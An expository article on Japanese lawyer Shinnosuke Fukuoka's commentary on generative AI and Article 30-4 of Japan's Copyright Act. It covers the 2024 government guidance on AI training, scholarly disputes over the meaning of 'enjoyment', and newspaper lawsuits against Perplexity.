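# Shinnosuke Fukuoka on generative AI, copyright and Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act

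## Fukuoka's work on AI law and the statute he interprets

Shinnosuke Fukuoka (福岡真之介) is a Japanese lawyer and a partner in the Tokyo office of Nishimura & Asahi. He writes, mostly for businesses, on the law of generative AI, which includes systems such as ChatGPT and Midjourney that produce text or images after training on very large collections of them. Training involves copying this material, much of which is in copyright, so a developer needs either permission or an exception. Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act allows anyone to use a work without permission when the purpose is not to enjoy what the work expresses, and training a model normally qualifies. In *生成AIにおける法律問題*, a newsletter on the legal problems of generative AI, Fukuoka (2023) described the use of works for machine learning in Japan as relatively, but not completely, free.

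### Career and public roles

Fukuoka graduated in law from the University of Tokyo in 1996 and received an LL.M. from Duke University in 2006. He is an attorney in both Japan and New York. Much of his practice is unrelated to technology. According to his profile at the law firm Nishimura & Asahi (*Shinnosuke Fukuoka*), he acted for Japan Airlines and the shipping company Daiichi Chuo Kisen in their insolvencies, and for creditors of the chip maker Elpida, the consumer lender Takefuji and the bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox. He also handles mergers and corporate governance.

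Fukuoka's public work on AI goes back to 2018. His slides on the terms of use of AI services, *利用規約を確認する観点と運用上の留意点*, list two appointments that year, one to the economy ministry's committee on guidelines for AI and data contracts and the other to the Cabinet Office's council on "human-centred" AI principles. In 2020 he joined a group of experts advising the telecoms company NTT on its AI charter. In 2024 he joined the communications and economy ministries' committee on AI guidelines for business and the Cabinet Office's study group on AI rules (AI制度研究会). University of Tokyo professor Yutaka Matsuo chairs the study group, according to the Cabinet Office's membership list, *AI制度研究会 構成員名簿*. In October 2025 Fukuoka's firm announced his appointment to the government's expert panel on AI strategy, which Matsuo also chairs. The panel's other members include executives of Sony, NEC and the start-up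 Sakana AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会 委員名簿*.

These posts concern AI policy rather than copyright policy. The firm's long list of his roles doesn't include a seat on the body that matters most for Article 30-4, a subcommittee of the Council for Cultural Affairs. On 15 March 2024 that subcommittee issued *AIと著作権に関する考え方について* ("General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan", the 2024 guidance), a non-binding statement of how it understood the law at that date. Fukuoka discusses the guidance as a practitioner interpreting a text written by others, and his readers are mainly companies that want to use the technology.

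### Writing on generative AI

By the time generative AI became an issue for businesses, Fukuoka had already published several books on AI, including a 362-page textbook on AI and data ethics in 2022. He wrote his first newsletter on generative AI and copyright alone, and it is dated 28 April 2023. Its four pages cover the copyright questions from building a model to using its output.

Fukuoka, Murata and Mizuguchi (2023) followed with an English newsletter on 11 July 2023. They kept the plan and much of the wording of the April text, but added a comparison with American fair use, an account of where Article 30-4 came from, a discussion of which country's law applies, and a warning about some kinds of fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of data). Fukuoka gave no such warning in April, when he treated base training and fine-tuning together.

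Nikkei BP published Fukuoka and Gai Matsushita's 303-page *生成AIの法的リスクと対策* ("Legal Risks and Measures for Generative AI") in October 2023. The book is for business readers and covers copyright alongside personal data, rights in one's likeness and trade secrets. Matsushita, a partner at Fukuoka's firm, has an engineering background and was on the team that drafted the government's 2018 contract guidelines on AI and data. Fukuoka sat on the committee for that project.

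Fukuoka and Matsushita's *生成AIの法的リスクと対策 増補改訂版* (expanded edition, December 2025) has 335 pages in five chapters. The first chapter is an overview, and two "basic" chapters cover the legal risks of developing and training AI and of generating and using its output. Two "applied" chapters cover building generative AI systems and the position of those who provide them. The publisher's summary for this edition also mentions the risks of automation by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

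Fukuoka's book closest to the present subject, *生成AIと著作権の論点*, appeared between the two editions. The legal publisher Shojihomu released the 275-page book in August 2025 and describes it as a practical guide that explains how generative AI works and then examines the copyright issues. The National Diet Library catalogues Fukuoka as its editor and author, but his firm's notice lists it under the title *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* and names the associate Masaya Sasaki as co-author. The notice also mentions an interview with Makiko Takabe, now of counsel at the firm, who presided over intellectual property cases for more than twenty of her forty-odd years as a judge.

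Catalogue entries and publishers' summaries describe the scope of these books but not their arguments, so Fukuoka's views on Article 30-4 have to come from his newsletters and slides, some of which he co-wrote. He is the sole author of the April 2023 newsletter, the slides on terms of use from about October 2025, and *AIのガバナンス* (Fukuoka, 2024), a set of slides on the governance of AI and intellectual property dated 29 February 2024. In the 2024 slides, he suggested that no single tool, such as copyright law, could solve every problem, and that the aim should be a consistent arrangement of laws, internal rules and contracts.

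Fukuoka co-wrote the July 2023 newsletter and the latest in the series, *生成AIによる肖像と声の無許諾利用への法的対応* (Fukuoka and Sasaki, 2025), on the unauthorised use of people's faces and voices. A view that appears in only one of these two is the joint view of its co-authors. The newsletters carry a notice that the opinions are the writers' own and not the firm's.

### Article 30-4

Copyright lets its holder control copying and various other uses of a work, but every copyright law makes exceptions. In the United States the broadest exception is fair use, under which a court weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. Whether a new kind of use is lawful may remain unknown until somebody sues. Japan's Copyright Act has a series of specific exceptions instead of a general one, and a use that fits none of them needs the holder's permission.

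Article 30-4 is one of these specific exceptions, and it owes its present form to an amendment of 2018. In the view of Fukuoka and colleagues, the amendment made the Japanese statute "one of the more 'relaxed' copyright acts in the world". The article is a single long sentence with a list in the middle and a proviso at the end. Taken apart, it sets three conditions, all of which a use must meet:

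1. The user does not aim to enjoy, or to have others enjoy, the thoughts or sentiments expressed in the work.
2. The use goes no further than its purpose requires.
3. The use does not unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright holder, in light of the type of work, what the work is for and the manner of the use.

If the conditions are met, the exception covers any method of use, including copying a work and giving a data set to someone else.

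Most of the argument is about the meaning of "enjoy" (享受). The Act defines a work as a creative expression of thoughts or sentiments, and Article 30-4 uses the same vocabulary. To enjoy a work is to take in what it expresses, as the reader of a novel or the viewer of a film does. A program that extracts statistical regularities from a million novels does not enjoy them in this sense, and usually neither does the company that runs it. Article 30-4 does not apply where someone does aim at enjoyment (an "enjoyment purpose").

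Article 30-4 lists three cases in which a work is used without an enjoyment purpose. Item 1 is testing for the development or practical application of technology for recording or otherwise exploiting works, as when a manufacturer copies a film to try out a new recorder. Item 2, the one that matters for AI, is information analysis, which the Act defines as extracting information about the language, sounds, images or other elements of a large number of works, or of other large quantities of information, and comparing, classifying or otherwise analysing it. Fukuoka holds that using works as training data usually falls under this item. Item 3 covers other uses in computer processing in which no human perceives the expression of the work, except running a computer program. The three items are examples, because the article also covers "other cases" without an enjoyment purpose.

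Fukuoka does little more than restate the second condition, necessity, in both 2023 newsletters. He gives much more attention to the third, the proviso, which he describes as a case-by-case adjustment between the interests of copyright holders and users. In April 2023 he thought its reach was unclear.

That admission bears on the contrast with fair use, which is easy to exaggerate. A developer in Japan starts from a better position than one in the United States because the statute explicitly mentions information analysis. But the main rule is an open category, and a court applying the proviso must make a judgment on the facts similar to the one an American court makes when it considers the market for a work. The Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright policy, classes the article among Japan's "flexible" exceptions.

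Article 102 of the Act extends the exception beyond authors' copyright to neighbouring rights, the separate rights of performers and record producers. On this basis, Fukuoka and Sasaki apply it to recordings of singers and voice actors.

Fukuoka and colleagues say there is no settled view on the geographical reach of Article 30-4. They start from the principle that the law of the country where a work is exploited decides whether the exploitation infringes, and they treat the server's location as one relevant factor. A foreign company that trains its model on servers abroad probably could not invoke Article 30-4, even if its customers are in Japan, whereas a company that trains in Japan for customers abroad probably could. They note that some commentators do not consider a server in Japan enough by itself.

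### Four stages

Whether a company may "use a novel with AI" is not a question this law can answer as it stands, because several different acts go under that description. Fukuoka's April 2023 newsletter separates four stages:

- **Base training.** A developer builds a large model from a very large data set, adjusting the model's internal numerical values until its output shows the characteristics and regularities of the data.
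- **Fine-tuning.** Someone takes an existing model, such as GPT-4, and trains it further on data from a particular field or company. Fukuoka compares the result to a semi-bespoke suit.
- **Prompt.** A user types in a request or supplies an image.
- **Output.** The system returns a text or a picture.

Text and image generators differ technically, but he applies the same legal analysis to both.

Fukuoka writes that discussing these stages without distinguishing them causes confusion. He does not elaborate, but the reasons become apparent in how he later treats the stages. One is that different people are responsible for different stages. Few companies have the technical skill and money for base training, so he directs the ordinary company's attention to fine-tuning, prompts and outputs.

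The legal question also differs between training, prompts and outputs. For training, it is whether Article 30-4 permits the copying of works into a data set. The article is still relevant to prompts, but its provision on information analysis generally is not, because a user who pastes in one picture is not analysing a large quantity of material. The question is then whether the user has an enjoyment purpose. For outputs, the issue is ordinary infringement, which requires similarity and reliance. Similarity means that the creative expression of the earlier work can be recognised in the later one. Reliance means that the later work was based on the earlier one rather than made independently.

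Lawful training therefore does not make every output lawful, and an infringing output does not by itself prove that the developer broke the law in training the model. People who argue about "AI and copyright" in general tend to treat the legality of training and the legality of outputs as one question, and the division into stages helps prevent this.

The scheme has since changed somewhat. In July 2023 Fukuoka and colleagues grouped the four stages into two pairs, training a model and using one. The December 2025 newsletter on faces and voices has only two stages, the first covering training and the second covering generation and use. Two stages are enough for many purposes, but dividing training further is still useful because the main rule of Article 30-4 depends on purpose. A developer who trains a model on millions of miscellaneous pictures may have a quite different purpose from an enthusiast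 who fine-tunes it on a single artist's drawings.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a common technique, fits the scheme badly. A RAG system looks up documents when a user asks a question and uses them to write its answer. Copying those documents is not part of training the model, and the user may never have chosen or even seen them.

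## Fukuoka's reading of Article 30-4 and the 2024 guidance on training

In 2023 Fukuoka covered the training stage in only a few paragraphs. He wrote that training normally counts as information analysis and needs no permission, unless it has an enjoyment purpose or the proviso applies. He left open what happens when a contract forbids the training. The 2024 guidance came less than a year after his first newsletter and covers most of these points in far more detail.

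### When training has an enjoyment purpose

In July 2023 Fukuoka and colleagues wrote that Article 30-4 does not apply when, for instance, the training aims to produce new creations in which people can perceive the essential characteristics of the original. They mentioned LoRA (Low-Rank Adaptation), a fine-tuning method that takes little compute and can make an image model reproduce a given character or art style from a few examples. They advised careful legal analysis of whether Article 30-4 covers such training, but did not call it unlawful.

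Their wording resembles the test for similarity in infringement cases. At the training stage there is no later work, so the question is what the developer intends the model to produce.

The Agency for Cultural Affairs explained the reasoning behind the enjoyment test in its 2019 guidance on the flexible exceptions, *デジタル化・ネットワーク化の進展に対応した柔軟な権利制限規定に関する基本的な考え方*. People pay for works to satisfy intellectual or emotional needs, so a use that serves no such need normally doesn't deprive the copyright holder of a paying customer. To determine the purpose of a use, the Agency considers how the work is used and how the use came about, as well as what the user says. For example, a company that invites a large audience to a "test screening" of a film has an enjoyment purpose even if it says it is developing film technology.

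In the 2024 guidance, the subcommittee applied this to generative AI. One act of copying can have several purposes, and Article 30-4 does not apply if any of them is enjoyment. The clearest case is deliberate overfitting, in which a developer trains a model to reproduce its training examples. The same test applies to the database of a RAG system. If the operator wants the system to output the creative expression of the documents, copying them into the database falls outside Article 30-4, though another exception, Article 47-5, may allow minor extracts. On the subcommittee's reading, a developer cannot rely on the label "information analysis" while also wanting the model to output the expression, a point the July newsletter made only briefly. Fukuoka's co-author Matsushita (2025), in *機械学習への著作権法30条の4の適用について*, disagrees and argues that machine learning cannot have an enjoyment purpose.

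The subcommittee also limited the rule to enjoyment of the copied work, so a developer who wants to enjoy the model's new pictures does not have an enjoyment purpose for that reason alone. Only the purpose at the time of training counts. If the finished model produces something close to a training image, that does not usually prove by itself that the developer had an enjoyment purpose. Such output becomes evidence of one only when it is remarkably frequent and users did not provoke it with their prompts.

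The word "remarkably" was missing from the draft of December 2023, according to Ueno (2024) in *'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan*. Ueno, a Waseda University professor who sat on the subcommittee, objected that the draft might make developers think they would lose the exception unless they prevented frequent similar output. The subcommittee then added the word.

In a July 2024 checklist, *AIと著作権に関するチェックリスト＆ガイダンス*, the Agency pointed out that the party relying on an exception must in principle show that it meets the conditions. It recommended that developers keep records of where their data came from and why they chose a given training method. Filters that stop a model from producing near-copies also count in the developer's favour.

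### Fifty drawings by one illustrator

Fukuoka and colleagues put characters and art styles into the same example, but the subcommittee treated them differently. Suppose a studio copies 50 drawings by one illustrator and fine-tunes an image model on them so that it will draw her characters.

Both texts lead to the same result. The studio wants pictures in which people recognise the creative expression of the illustrator's drawings, so it has an enjoyment purpose and needs her permission. Without it, the studio infringes copyright when it copies the drawings for training, before the model has produced any pictures. The illustrator could seek an injunction, and damages if the studio acted intentionally or negligently. The subcommittee thought that courts would not normally order the disposal of a trained model, except when the model is highly likely to produce near-copies of its training data.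 It expected this to be true of many models trained with an enjoyment purpose.

Now suppose the studio starts again with the same 50 drawings, this time to learn only her general style, so that the model can draw new figures in it. The July newsletter warns about this case but doesn't resolve it. The 2024 guidance starts from the principle that copyright protects expression and not ideas. If her style is only an idea, the studio can aim to reproduce it without having an enjoyment purpose. But a small body of work by one person may share creative expression as well as style, for example if the same distinctive face appears in drawing after drawing. If the studio intends the model to output that expression, it is in the same position as in the first run. Article 30-4 remains available if the studio has no such intention, even where the drawings strongly influence the output.

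The answer therefore depends on what the drawings have in common and what the studio wanted, and a court may find both hard to establish. If most of the 50 drawings show her characters, the model may generate them even when users don't ask for them. If this happens remarkably often, it is evidence against the studio. The studio would be safer if it left those drawings out or filtered the output.

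A smaller difficulty is whether 50 is enough. Information analysis requires a large quantity of material, but neither Fukuoka nor the subcommittee gives a minimum. This should matter little, however, because Article 30-4 also covers other uses without an enjoyment purpose.

The Agency's checklist includes additional training on a small number of works by a particular creator among the cases in which Article 30-4 may not apply. A note limits this to training that aims to output the creative expression of those works. Readers who miss the note could easily misjudge the second run, because they may think all training on one artist is suspect. The guidance thus settles the case of the characters, as far as a non-binding text can. For style, it narrows the uncertainty by supplying a test, but how the test applies to a given set of drawings remains open.

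### Unreasonable harm

Even if the second run has no enjoyment purpose, the illustrator can invoke the proviso. She could argue that she will lose commissions to a large number of pictures in her style.

She could not have learned from Fukuoka's 2023 texts whether this argument works. In April he took two questions from the Agency's 2019 guidance: whether the use conflicts with the existing market for the work, and whether it hampers a potential future market for it. He also used the Agency's example, in which someone sells a database that organises a large amount of information for easy analysis, and a developer copies it as training data without permission. The harm is easy to identify because the seller made the database for customers like this developer. Beyond that, Fukuoka wrote, the notion of unreasonable harm is abstract and its reach admittedly unclear. He and his co-authors repeated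 the point in July.

The second market question seems to favour the illustrator, but the subcommittee was divided. Its main view was that there is no unreasonable prejudice if the new pictures share only ideas with hers, since copyright never protected her against that kind of competition. But according to "a certain number" of opinions, the proviso could apply if AI output displaces demand for a particular creator. According to Ueno, this is the only passage in which the subcommittee recorded the minority's opinion in the main text instead of a footnote. He rejects that opinion and compares the case with reverse engineering, in which a programmer takes a program apart to learn how it works. Article 30-4 undisputedly covers this, and he doubts that the proviso should apply merely because a rival program built on the same unprotected elements costs the first developer money. The analogy is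 good for ideas in the strict sense, but less helpful when nobody can tell where an illustrator's style ends and her expression begins.

So the guidance leaves the illustrator's argument open, though it mostly favors the studio. The subcommittee added that someone who generates such pictures could still be liable in tort for harming the illustrator's business or personal interests, if the ordinary conditions for liability are met.

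Databases take up much more of the discussion because Japan's first exception for information analysis, introduced in 2009, excluded only databases made for people who carry out such analysis. The 2018 amendment replaced that exclusion with the more general wording of the present proviso. The main uncertainty behind Fukuoka's complaint is whether the proviso also covers other kinds of work, and the subcommittee did not resolve it. Ueno argues that copying which was lawful before 2018 should fall under the proviso only if it involves a database made for analysts, because the legislature meant to widen the freedom to analyse works.

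On databases, though, the guidance is more specific than anything Fukuoka had in 2023. A database can qualify if customers obtain it online, including through an API, which lets one program fetch data from another. The subcommittee considered a website that shows articles to readers and also sells access to an organised collection of them through an API. A developer who avoids the fee by copying the articles from the public pages may come under the proviso. Ueno stresses that the conditions are demanding. The law protects a database as a work only if the selection or arrangement of its contents is creative, and the developer must have copied enough to reproduce that creativity. Even then, the developer infringes only the copyright in the database, not in the individual articles.

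Many websites use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, programs that collect web pages automatically, to stay away from some or all of their pages. In the subcommittee's view, a copyright holder's objection alone does not remove a work from Article 30-4. However, if a publisher blocks AI crawlers and has sold or licensed databases for analysis before, one may infer from this that it plans to sell one containing the data on its site. A developer who gets round the block and collects the data in bulk may then harm the future market for that database. The guidance cites *The New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and *The Guardian* as publishers that combine blocks with licensing. A footnote records the opinion that the proviso should not apply even in these circumstances.

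Japan therefore has no general opt-out, and a robots.txt file on the illustrator's own site would give her little protection unless she sold her drawings as a data set for analysis or evidently planned to. The law firm Abe, Ikubo & Katayama describes the position the same way in the Japan chapter of Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026). Ueno criticises the Agency's checklist on this point. It tells copyright holders they can legally prevent unauthorised training on their works by selling them in a database for AI training, whereas the guidance protects only the database.

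Neither of Fukuoka's 2023 newsletters discusses pirated copies. The subcommittee accepted that a developer who gathers data from the whole internet often cannot tell which copies are illegal, but it told developers to strictly refrain from collecting data from sites they know host pirated works. It did not conclude that such copying falls outside Article 30-4, and the question remains open. It did say that a developer who knew about the piracy is more likely to be liable if the finished model produces infringing output. According to one opinion in a footnote, knowledge of the piracy should also weigh in favour of applying the proviso. Abe, Ikubo & Katayama note that Article 30-4 contains no requirement of lawful access.

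Fukuoka's 2023 admission about the proviso as a whole has held up well. In September 2026, the same firm still called the proviso's interpretation partly unsettled and expected the newspaper publishers' lawsuits against the AI search company Perplexity to reduce the uncertainty.

### Contracts and servers abroad

Contractual override is the question of whether a contract or a website's terms can forbid a use that the Copyright Act permits. Fukuoka gave as examples a site whose terms rule out commercial use or AI training, and data that a company received under a contract limiting its use to another purpose. In April 2023 he took no side, calling the debate complicated and referring readers to a study the economy ministry had commissioned.

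The guidance on training does not address whether a website's terms can override Article 30-4. The subcommittee's comments on objections answer part of this question, since a notice that nobody has agreed to is only an objection and does not stop the article from applying. If the developer has accepted the terms, for instance when signing up for an API, the website may have a claim for breach of contract, separate from copyright, according to Abe, Ikubo & Katayama. It could bring that claim only against those who agreed to the terms, while a copyright holder can sue anyone who infringes. Whether a court would enforce a term that takes away a freedom granted by the Act is as unsettled as it was in 2023.

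The guidance is more useful on territorial reach, where Fukuoka and colleagues had treated the server's location as a relevant factor. For damages, the subcommittee wrote that a court in principle applies the law of the place where the harmful result occurred. For an injunction, it noted a view that the court should apply the law of the country that protects the work against the use in question. It also listed facts that make Japanese law more likely to apply. One, consistent with Fukuoka and colleagues' view, is that the program collecting the training data runs on a server in Japan. Another is that a service transmits output containing existing works to users in Japan.

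A company that trains its model abroad may therefore be unable to invoke Article 30-4 for the training but still face Japanese law over the output. The subcommittee presented these points as provisional and left the decision to the courts. It also recorded the opinion that Japanese law can apply if the person who gave the command was in Japan.

### The legal weight of the guidance

The guidance does not bind courts. Copyright law governs relations between private parties, and the subcommittee acknowledged that judges decide how to interpret it in individual cases. It issued its views anyway because there were hardly any judgments on generative AI and public concern was spreading quickly. If the illustrator sued the studio, the court could adopt the minority's reading of the proviso, or one that nobody on the subcommittee had proposed. Practitioners writing in Chambers' *Trade Marks & Copyright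 2025* (2025) add that the guidance often gives several possible views on an issue instead of recommending one.

Fukuoka drew attention to this status before the text was final. In his talk on AI governance on 29 February 2024, the day the subcommittee last met on the draft, one slide quoted the draft's statement that it did not replace judicial decisions. The next slide quoted an objection by eleven academics and included no comment of his own.

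The academics, Kaneko, Kinoshita, Kojima and colleagues (2024), had submitted *「AIと著作権に関する考え方について（素案）」に対する意見* on 12 February, the last day of a public consultation that drew almost 25,000 comments. They accepted that setting out the issues was useful, but objected that the draft went too far into disputed and hypothetical cases. They singled out the inference that technical blocks point to a future database. Because copyright infringement can be a crime, they feared that an official body's mention of possible infringement would discourage new forms of expression and AI research. They also feared that the public would treat the draft as the only officially approved reading and stretch it further as the technology changed. They thought the draft encouraged this by calling for efforts to publicise its content and educate the public.

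Ueno lists one of the signatories, Toshiya Kaneko, among the commentators who argue that training aimed at a particular creator may come under the proviso, so the protest did not come only from supporters of free training.

The academics asked for a prominent statement that the text was neither legally binding nor an officially approved interpretation. The cover of the final version has a statement that the text is not binding, but not that the interpretation lacks official approval. It adds that the text gives the subcommittee's view at the time of publication and makes no definitive legal assessment of any existing AI system. The subcommittee also kept the passage on technical blocks, but limited it to the copyright in the database and recorded dissenting opinions in footnotes. Less than five months later, the Agency turned the guidance into its checklist for developers and users, with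 a warning that complying with every item does not guarantee freedom from liability.

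## Lawyers and publishers who would draw the line elsewhere

The 2024 guidance does not bind the courts, so lawyers can still argue for a different line. Gai Matsushita, Fukuoka's co-author on the 2023 book, makes the fullest argument for a wider Article 30-4. He published his 2025 article as a personal opinion, so it is not evidence of Fukuoka's views. Matsushita would in principle let a developer train on other people's works without permission, even if the developer wants the model to reproduce them. Newspapers and manga artists, by contrast, want a say in whether AI companies use their work, and payment when they do.

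### Matsushita's case for free training

The argument starts from a distinction that officials drew while preparing the 2018 amendment. Perceiving a work means learning what it looks or sounds like, while enjoying it means going further and savouring it, so enjoyment requires perception. The officials reasoned that in machine learning a computer copies and analyses works, normally without displaying them to anyone, so no enjoyment takes place and Article 30-4 applies. Matsushita objects that the subcommittee considered whether a developer might have an enjoyment purpose without first considering whether training involves any human perception.

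The drafting history also contains an example that is awkward for Matsushita. A firm scans its customers' books automatically, without anyone looking at the pages. One of the officials nevertheless wrote that the scanning has an enjoyment purpose, because the customers will read the files. Matsushita answers that training produces only a model, a set of numerical weights in which nobody can see the original works. He adds that a picture appears only when someone, often a different person, later enters a prompt, and that this is a separate act.

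This answer works well for a company that trains a general model and cannot know what its users will request. It is less convincing for the studio that fine-tunes a model on 50 drawings by one illustrator to generate her characters. Whether Article 30-4 applies depends on the purpose of the use, including any purpose of letting others enjoy the work, and a purpose can extend beyond the next technical step. Matsushita concedes that one could assess training and generation together when the same party does both, but he would still keep them apart so that developers can predict whether their training is lawful. The need for predictability supports having a clear rule, but does little to explain what "purpose" means. The officials were also describing what training normally involved in 2018, before image generators made near-copies a practical concern.

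Matsushita's second argument concerns the list in Article 30-4, where item 2 gives information analysis as an example of use without an enjoyment purpose. He infers that a use that meets the definition of information analysis needs no further test of its purpose. Otherwise, he argues, item 2 would serve no function, and the burden of proof would be unclear in a field where infringement can be a crime. The 2009 exception for information analysis had no enjoyment test, and a parliamentary resolution accompanying the 2018 amendment called for existing freedoms to continue. His example is a developer who adjusts a translation system's training data to obtain more polished phrasing. The developer arguably wants the system to output expression from the data, yet the 2009 exception allowed the copying.

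The wording allows this reading but does not require it. Information analysis may be listed because it normally has no enjoyment purpose, and the subcommittee held that the exception does not apply when such a purpose is also present. According to Matsushita, most scholars agree with the subcommittee. Those who disagree include the copyright scholar Yasuyuki Echi and Makiko Takabe, the former judge whose interview accompanies Fukuoka's 2025 book.

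Matsushita also argues that the result of information analysis does not contain the creative expression of the works analysed. An opponent could accept this and conclude that training a model to reproduce the illustrator's characters is not information analysis. Matsushita avoids that conclusion only by treating the model, not the pictures, as the result, so his second argument depends on his first. Takabe mentions the opponent's conclusion as one of three ways to reach the subcommittee's result without finding an enjoyment purpose. The other two are holding that the copying exceeds what is necessary and applying the proviso.

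Matsushita rejects both arguments. As Ueno has pointed out, copying all of an artist's work may be necessary to analyse her style. Matsushita thinks the proviso protects only income from markets for non-enjoyment uses, such as selling databases to analysts. It applies only when a use has no enjoyment purpose, and such a use cannot compete directly with selling a novel to readers.

Most scholars share this narrow view of the proviso, but they usually also hold that training can have an enjoyment purpose. Echi denies that it can, but reads the proviso broadly and would apply it to a developer who targets one author's works to produce competing material in that author's style. Both positions leave a way to stop the studio at the training stage. Matsushita reads the proviso narrowly and also denies that training can have an enjoyment purpose, which leaves almost no way to stop the studio at that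 stage.

The proviso's text does not separate the two markets. It refers to the type of work, its purpose and the manner of use, and a court could consider lost sales under any of these. His better argument is that using the proviso against pictures that share only a style would protect an idea, which is also the subcommittee's main view. He accepts that the proviso could apply if AI training objectively became one of a work's purposes, though the bar would be high. In September 2026 Abe, Ikubo & Katayama found few public examples of licences for training content and no established market practice.

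The last step, that rights holders lose nothing because they can sue over outputs, is the weakest. A copyright holder can obtain an injunction only against someone who infringes or is likely to. In the *Rokuraku II* case of 2011, the Supreme Court was willing to treat a company as the party making copies when it fed television broadcasts into recorders under its control for its customers. Matsushita thinks a court could treat an AI developer similarly but admits this is uncertain, and Takabe expects it to happen rarely. He also acknowledges that a claim based on training could lead to an injunction sooner.

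Under Matsushita's reading, the illustrator would be worse off, because she would have to wait until infringing pictures appeared or were likely to, and then connect them to the studio. That is easy if the studio generates the pictures itself, but much harder if it releases the model to thousands of anonymous users. Matsushita replies that few cases would be decided differently, because frequent near-copies are evidence both of an enjoyment purpose in training and of the developer's responsibility for outputs. If he is right, his reading would do rights holders little harm, and developers would gain little except less fear of being sued over training alone.

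### Consent, transparency and payment

Publishers have objected mainly to the loss of readers and income. On 4 June 2025 the Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association (日本新聞協会) stressed the importance of recognising opt-outs such as robots.txt settings. It also complained that "zero-click search", in which users are satisfied with an AI-generated answer and never visit the site it came from, was getting worse. Ota and Sasaki (2025) summarise the statement in *読売新聞・日経新聞・朝日新聞によるパープレキシティ提訴*, a newsletter from Fukuoka's firm dated 11 December 2025.

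The complaint has force because a conventional search engine copies a newspaper's pages but sends it readers in return, who see advertisements or buy subscriptions. An answer engine can use the same article without sending the reader to the newspaper, yet it also depends on someone continuing to pay for the reporting. Narihara, a legal scholar at Kyushu University, treats news organisations and AI as parts of one ecosystem in *生成AIとメディアのエコシステム構築に向けた法的課題*. Generative AI competes with the media but can also make reporting more efficient, while articles provide useful training data. In his view, how to return the benefits to those who produced the data is an unresolved legal problem.

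The Japan Cartoonists Association (日本漫画協会) went further in a joint statement on 31 October 2025. According to Ota and Sasaki, it asked AI companies to get permission, make their training data transparent and fairly pay those who agree to the use. Transparency matters to the other two demands because an artist can't refuse a use she doesn't know about, or charge for it.

Article 30-4 contains none of these duties. The subcommittee has said that an objection alone does not exclude a work, so much of what the two associations want requires a change in the law. Their best argument under the existing text is a broad reading of the proviso. Toshiya Kaneko, one of the academics who protested against the draft guidance, would apply it where training is especially likely to lead people to enjoy the original work and could seriously affect its sales. The 2018 amendment was meant to remove the need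 for individual permission where a use has no great effect on the market for works, and publishers can reply that answer engines do have a great effect on it. The practical argument against a general opt-out is that a developer would again have to check the wishes of every rights holder before analysing a large collection.

### Lawful access in other countries

Ota and Sasaki assess the breadth of Article 30-4 by comparing it with the exceptions for information analysis in the United Kingdom, the European Union and Singapore. All three require lawful access to the material, and the British exception also excludes commercial analysis. In Singapore, a user who gets round a paywall or breaches a database's terms of use does not have lawful access. Japan has no such condition, and Ota and Sasaki follow Ueno's reading that the exception can cover analysis of articles taken from behind a paywall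 or music from a pirated CD.

Japan also allows any method of using the copies that the analysis requires, including transfer and online transmission. The British and EU exceptions permit copying and some retention, but not passing the copies on to others. Singapore permits some sharing. These differences help explain why Ueno once called Japan a "machine learning paradise".

Ota and Sasaki see value for innovation in the Japanese rule, but think the comparison gives reason to reconsider how well it protects rights holders. They note that other Japanese laws may restrict the same conduct. Unfair competition law may protect paywalled articles as data supplied only to particular customers, and bypassing the paywall may raise questions under the law on unauthorised computer access. A developer with a good defence under Article 30-4 could therefore still lose on another ground.

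American law has no lawful-access rule of this kind either, but courts can consider where the copies came from when they assess fair use. Ota and Sasaki report that the court in *Bartz v. Anthropic* accepted training on books as fair use but rejected that defence for more than seven million books that the company had downloaded from pirate sites for a general library. A Japanese court could consider the same facts only under the proviso, if at all.

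### The suits against Perplexity

The dispute reached the Tokyo District Court on 7 August 2025, when three companies of the Yomiuri newspaper group sued Perplexity, as The Star reported in *Yomiuri sues US AI startup over use of articles* (2025). Perplexity is an American company founded in 2022 whose service collects information from the web and composes answers to users' questions. The Yomiuri companies asked the court to stop the copying, have the copies deleted and award about 2.168 billion yen in damages.

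Yomiuri reached that figure by claiming 16,500 yen for each of 119,467 articles, which reflects its usual licence fees, according to Ota and Sasaki. That comes to about 1.97 billion yen, so the claim appears to include roughly a tenth more for something else, perhaps lawyers' fees. Yomiuri alleges infringement of its rights to copy and transmit the articles, as well as a tort for the loss of advertising income.

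Nikkei and Asahi jointly sued Perplexity on 26 August, each claiming 2.2 billion yen. They allege that Perplexity has copied and stored their articles since at least June 2024, according to MLex's *Japan's Nikkei, Asahi newspapers sue Perplexity AI for copyright infringement* (2025). They also say that it ignored their robots.txt settings and used articles that Nikkei reserves for paying subscribers. They say some answers gave false information while citing the newspapers as the source. They base a separate claim on this under the Unfair Competition Prevention Act, which prohibits damaging a competitor's reputation with false statements.

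Perplexity disputes the claims in both suits, according to two entries in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *Perplexity AI Faces Lawsuit in Japan Over Copyright Infringement* (2026) and *Japanese Newspapers Sue Perplexity AI for Unauthorized Article Use* (2026). Abe, Ikubo & Katayama described both cases as still pending on 2 September 2026.

### Why retrieval is a different case

A RAG system looks up its source documents each time it answers a question, while a language model doesn't use its training articles after training. The purpose of copying an article for RAG is therefore much more closely tied to what the user reads.

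Matsushita's argument offers Perplexity little help. His article deals only with training, and he relies on the fact that different people may train a model and use it, at different times. An answer engine's operator typically both collects the articles and delivers the answer. If it intends the answer to contain the articles' creative expression, then on the subcommittee's reading it has an enjoyment purpose and cannot use Article 30-4.

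The 2018 amendment sorted copyright exceptions partly by how much harm the permitted uses cause. Article 30-4 covers uses that normally cause no harm, and Article 47-5 covers uses that may cause a little. The first paragraph of Article 47-5 permits minor use of a work when this is incidental to providing the results of a computerised search or analysis. Abe, Ikubo & Katayama give the example of a search engine that displays a short snippet. The second paragraph permits the copying needed to prepare for such use.

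A link with two lines from an article fits this description. Reproducing several paragraphs does not look minor, and if those paragraphs make up the answer, they are hardly incidental to it. Matsushita notes that commentators also expect the result of an analysis to be clearly distinguishable from the work displayed with it. The two are easy to tell apart in a list of links and snippets, but a RAG system may blend them into a single paragraph.

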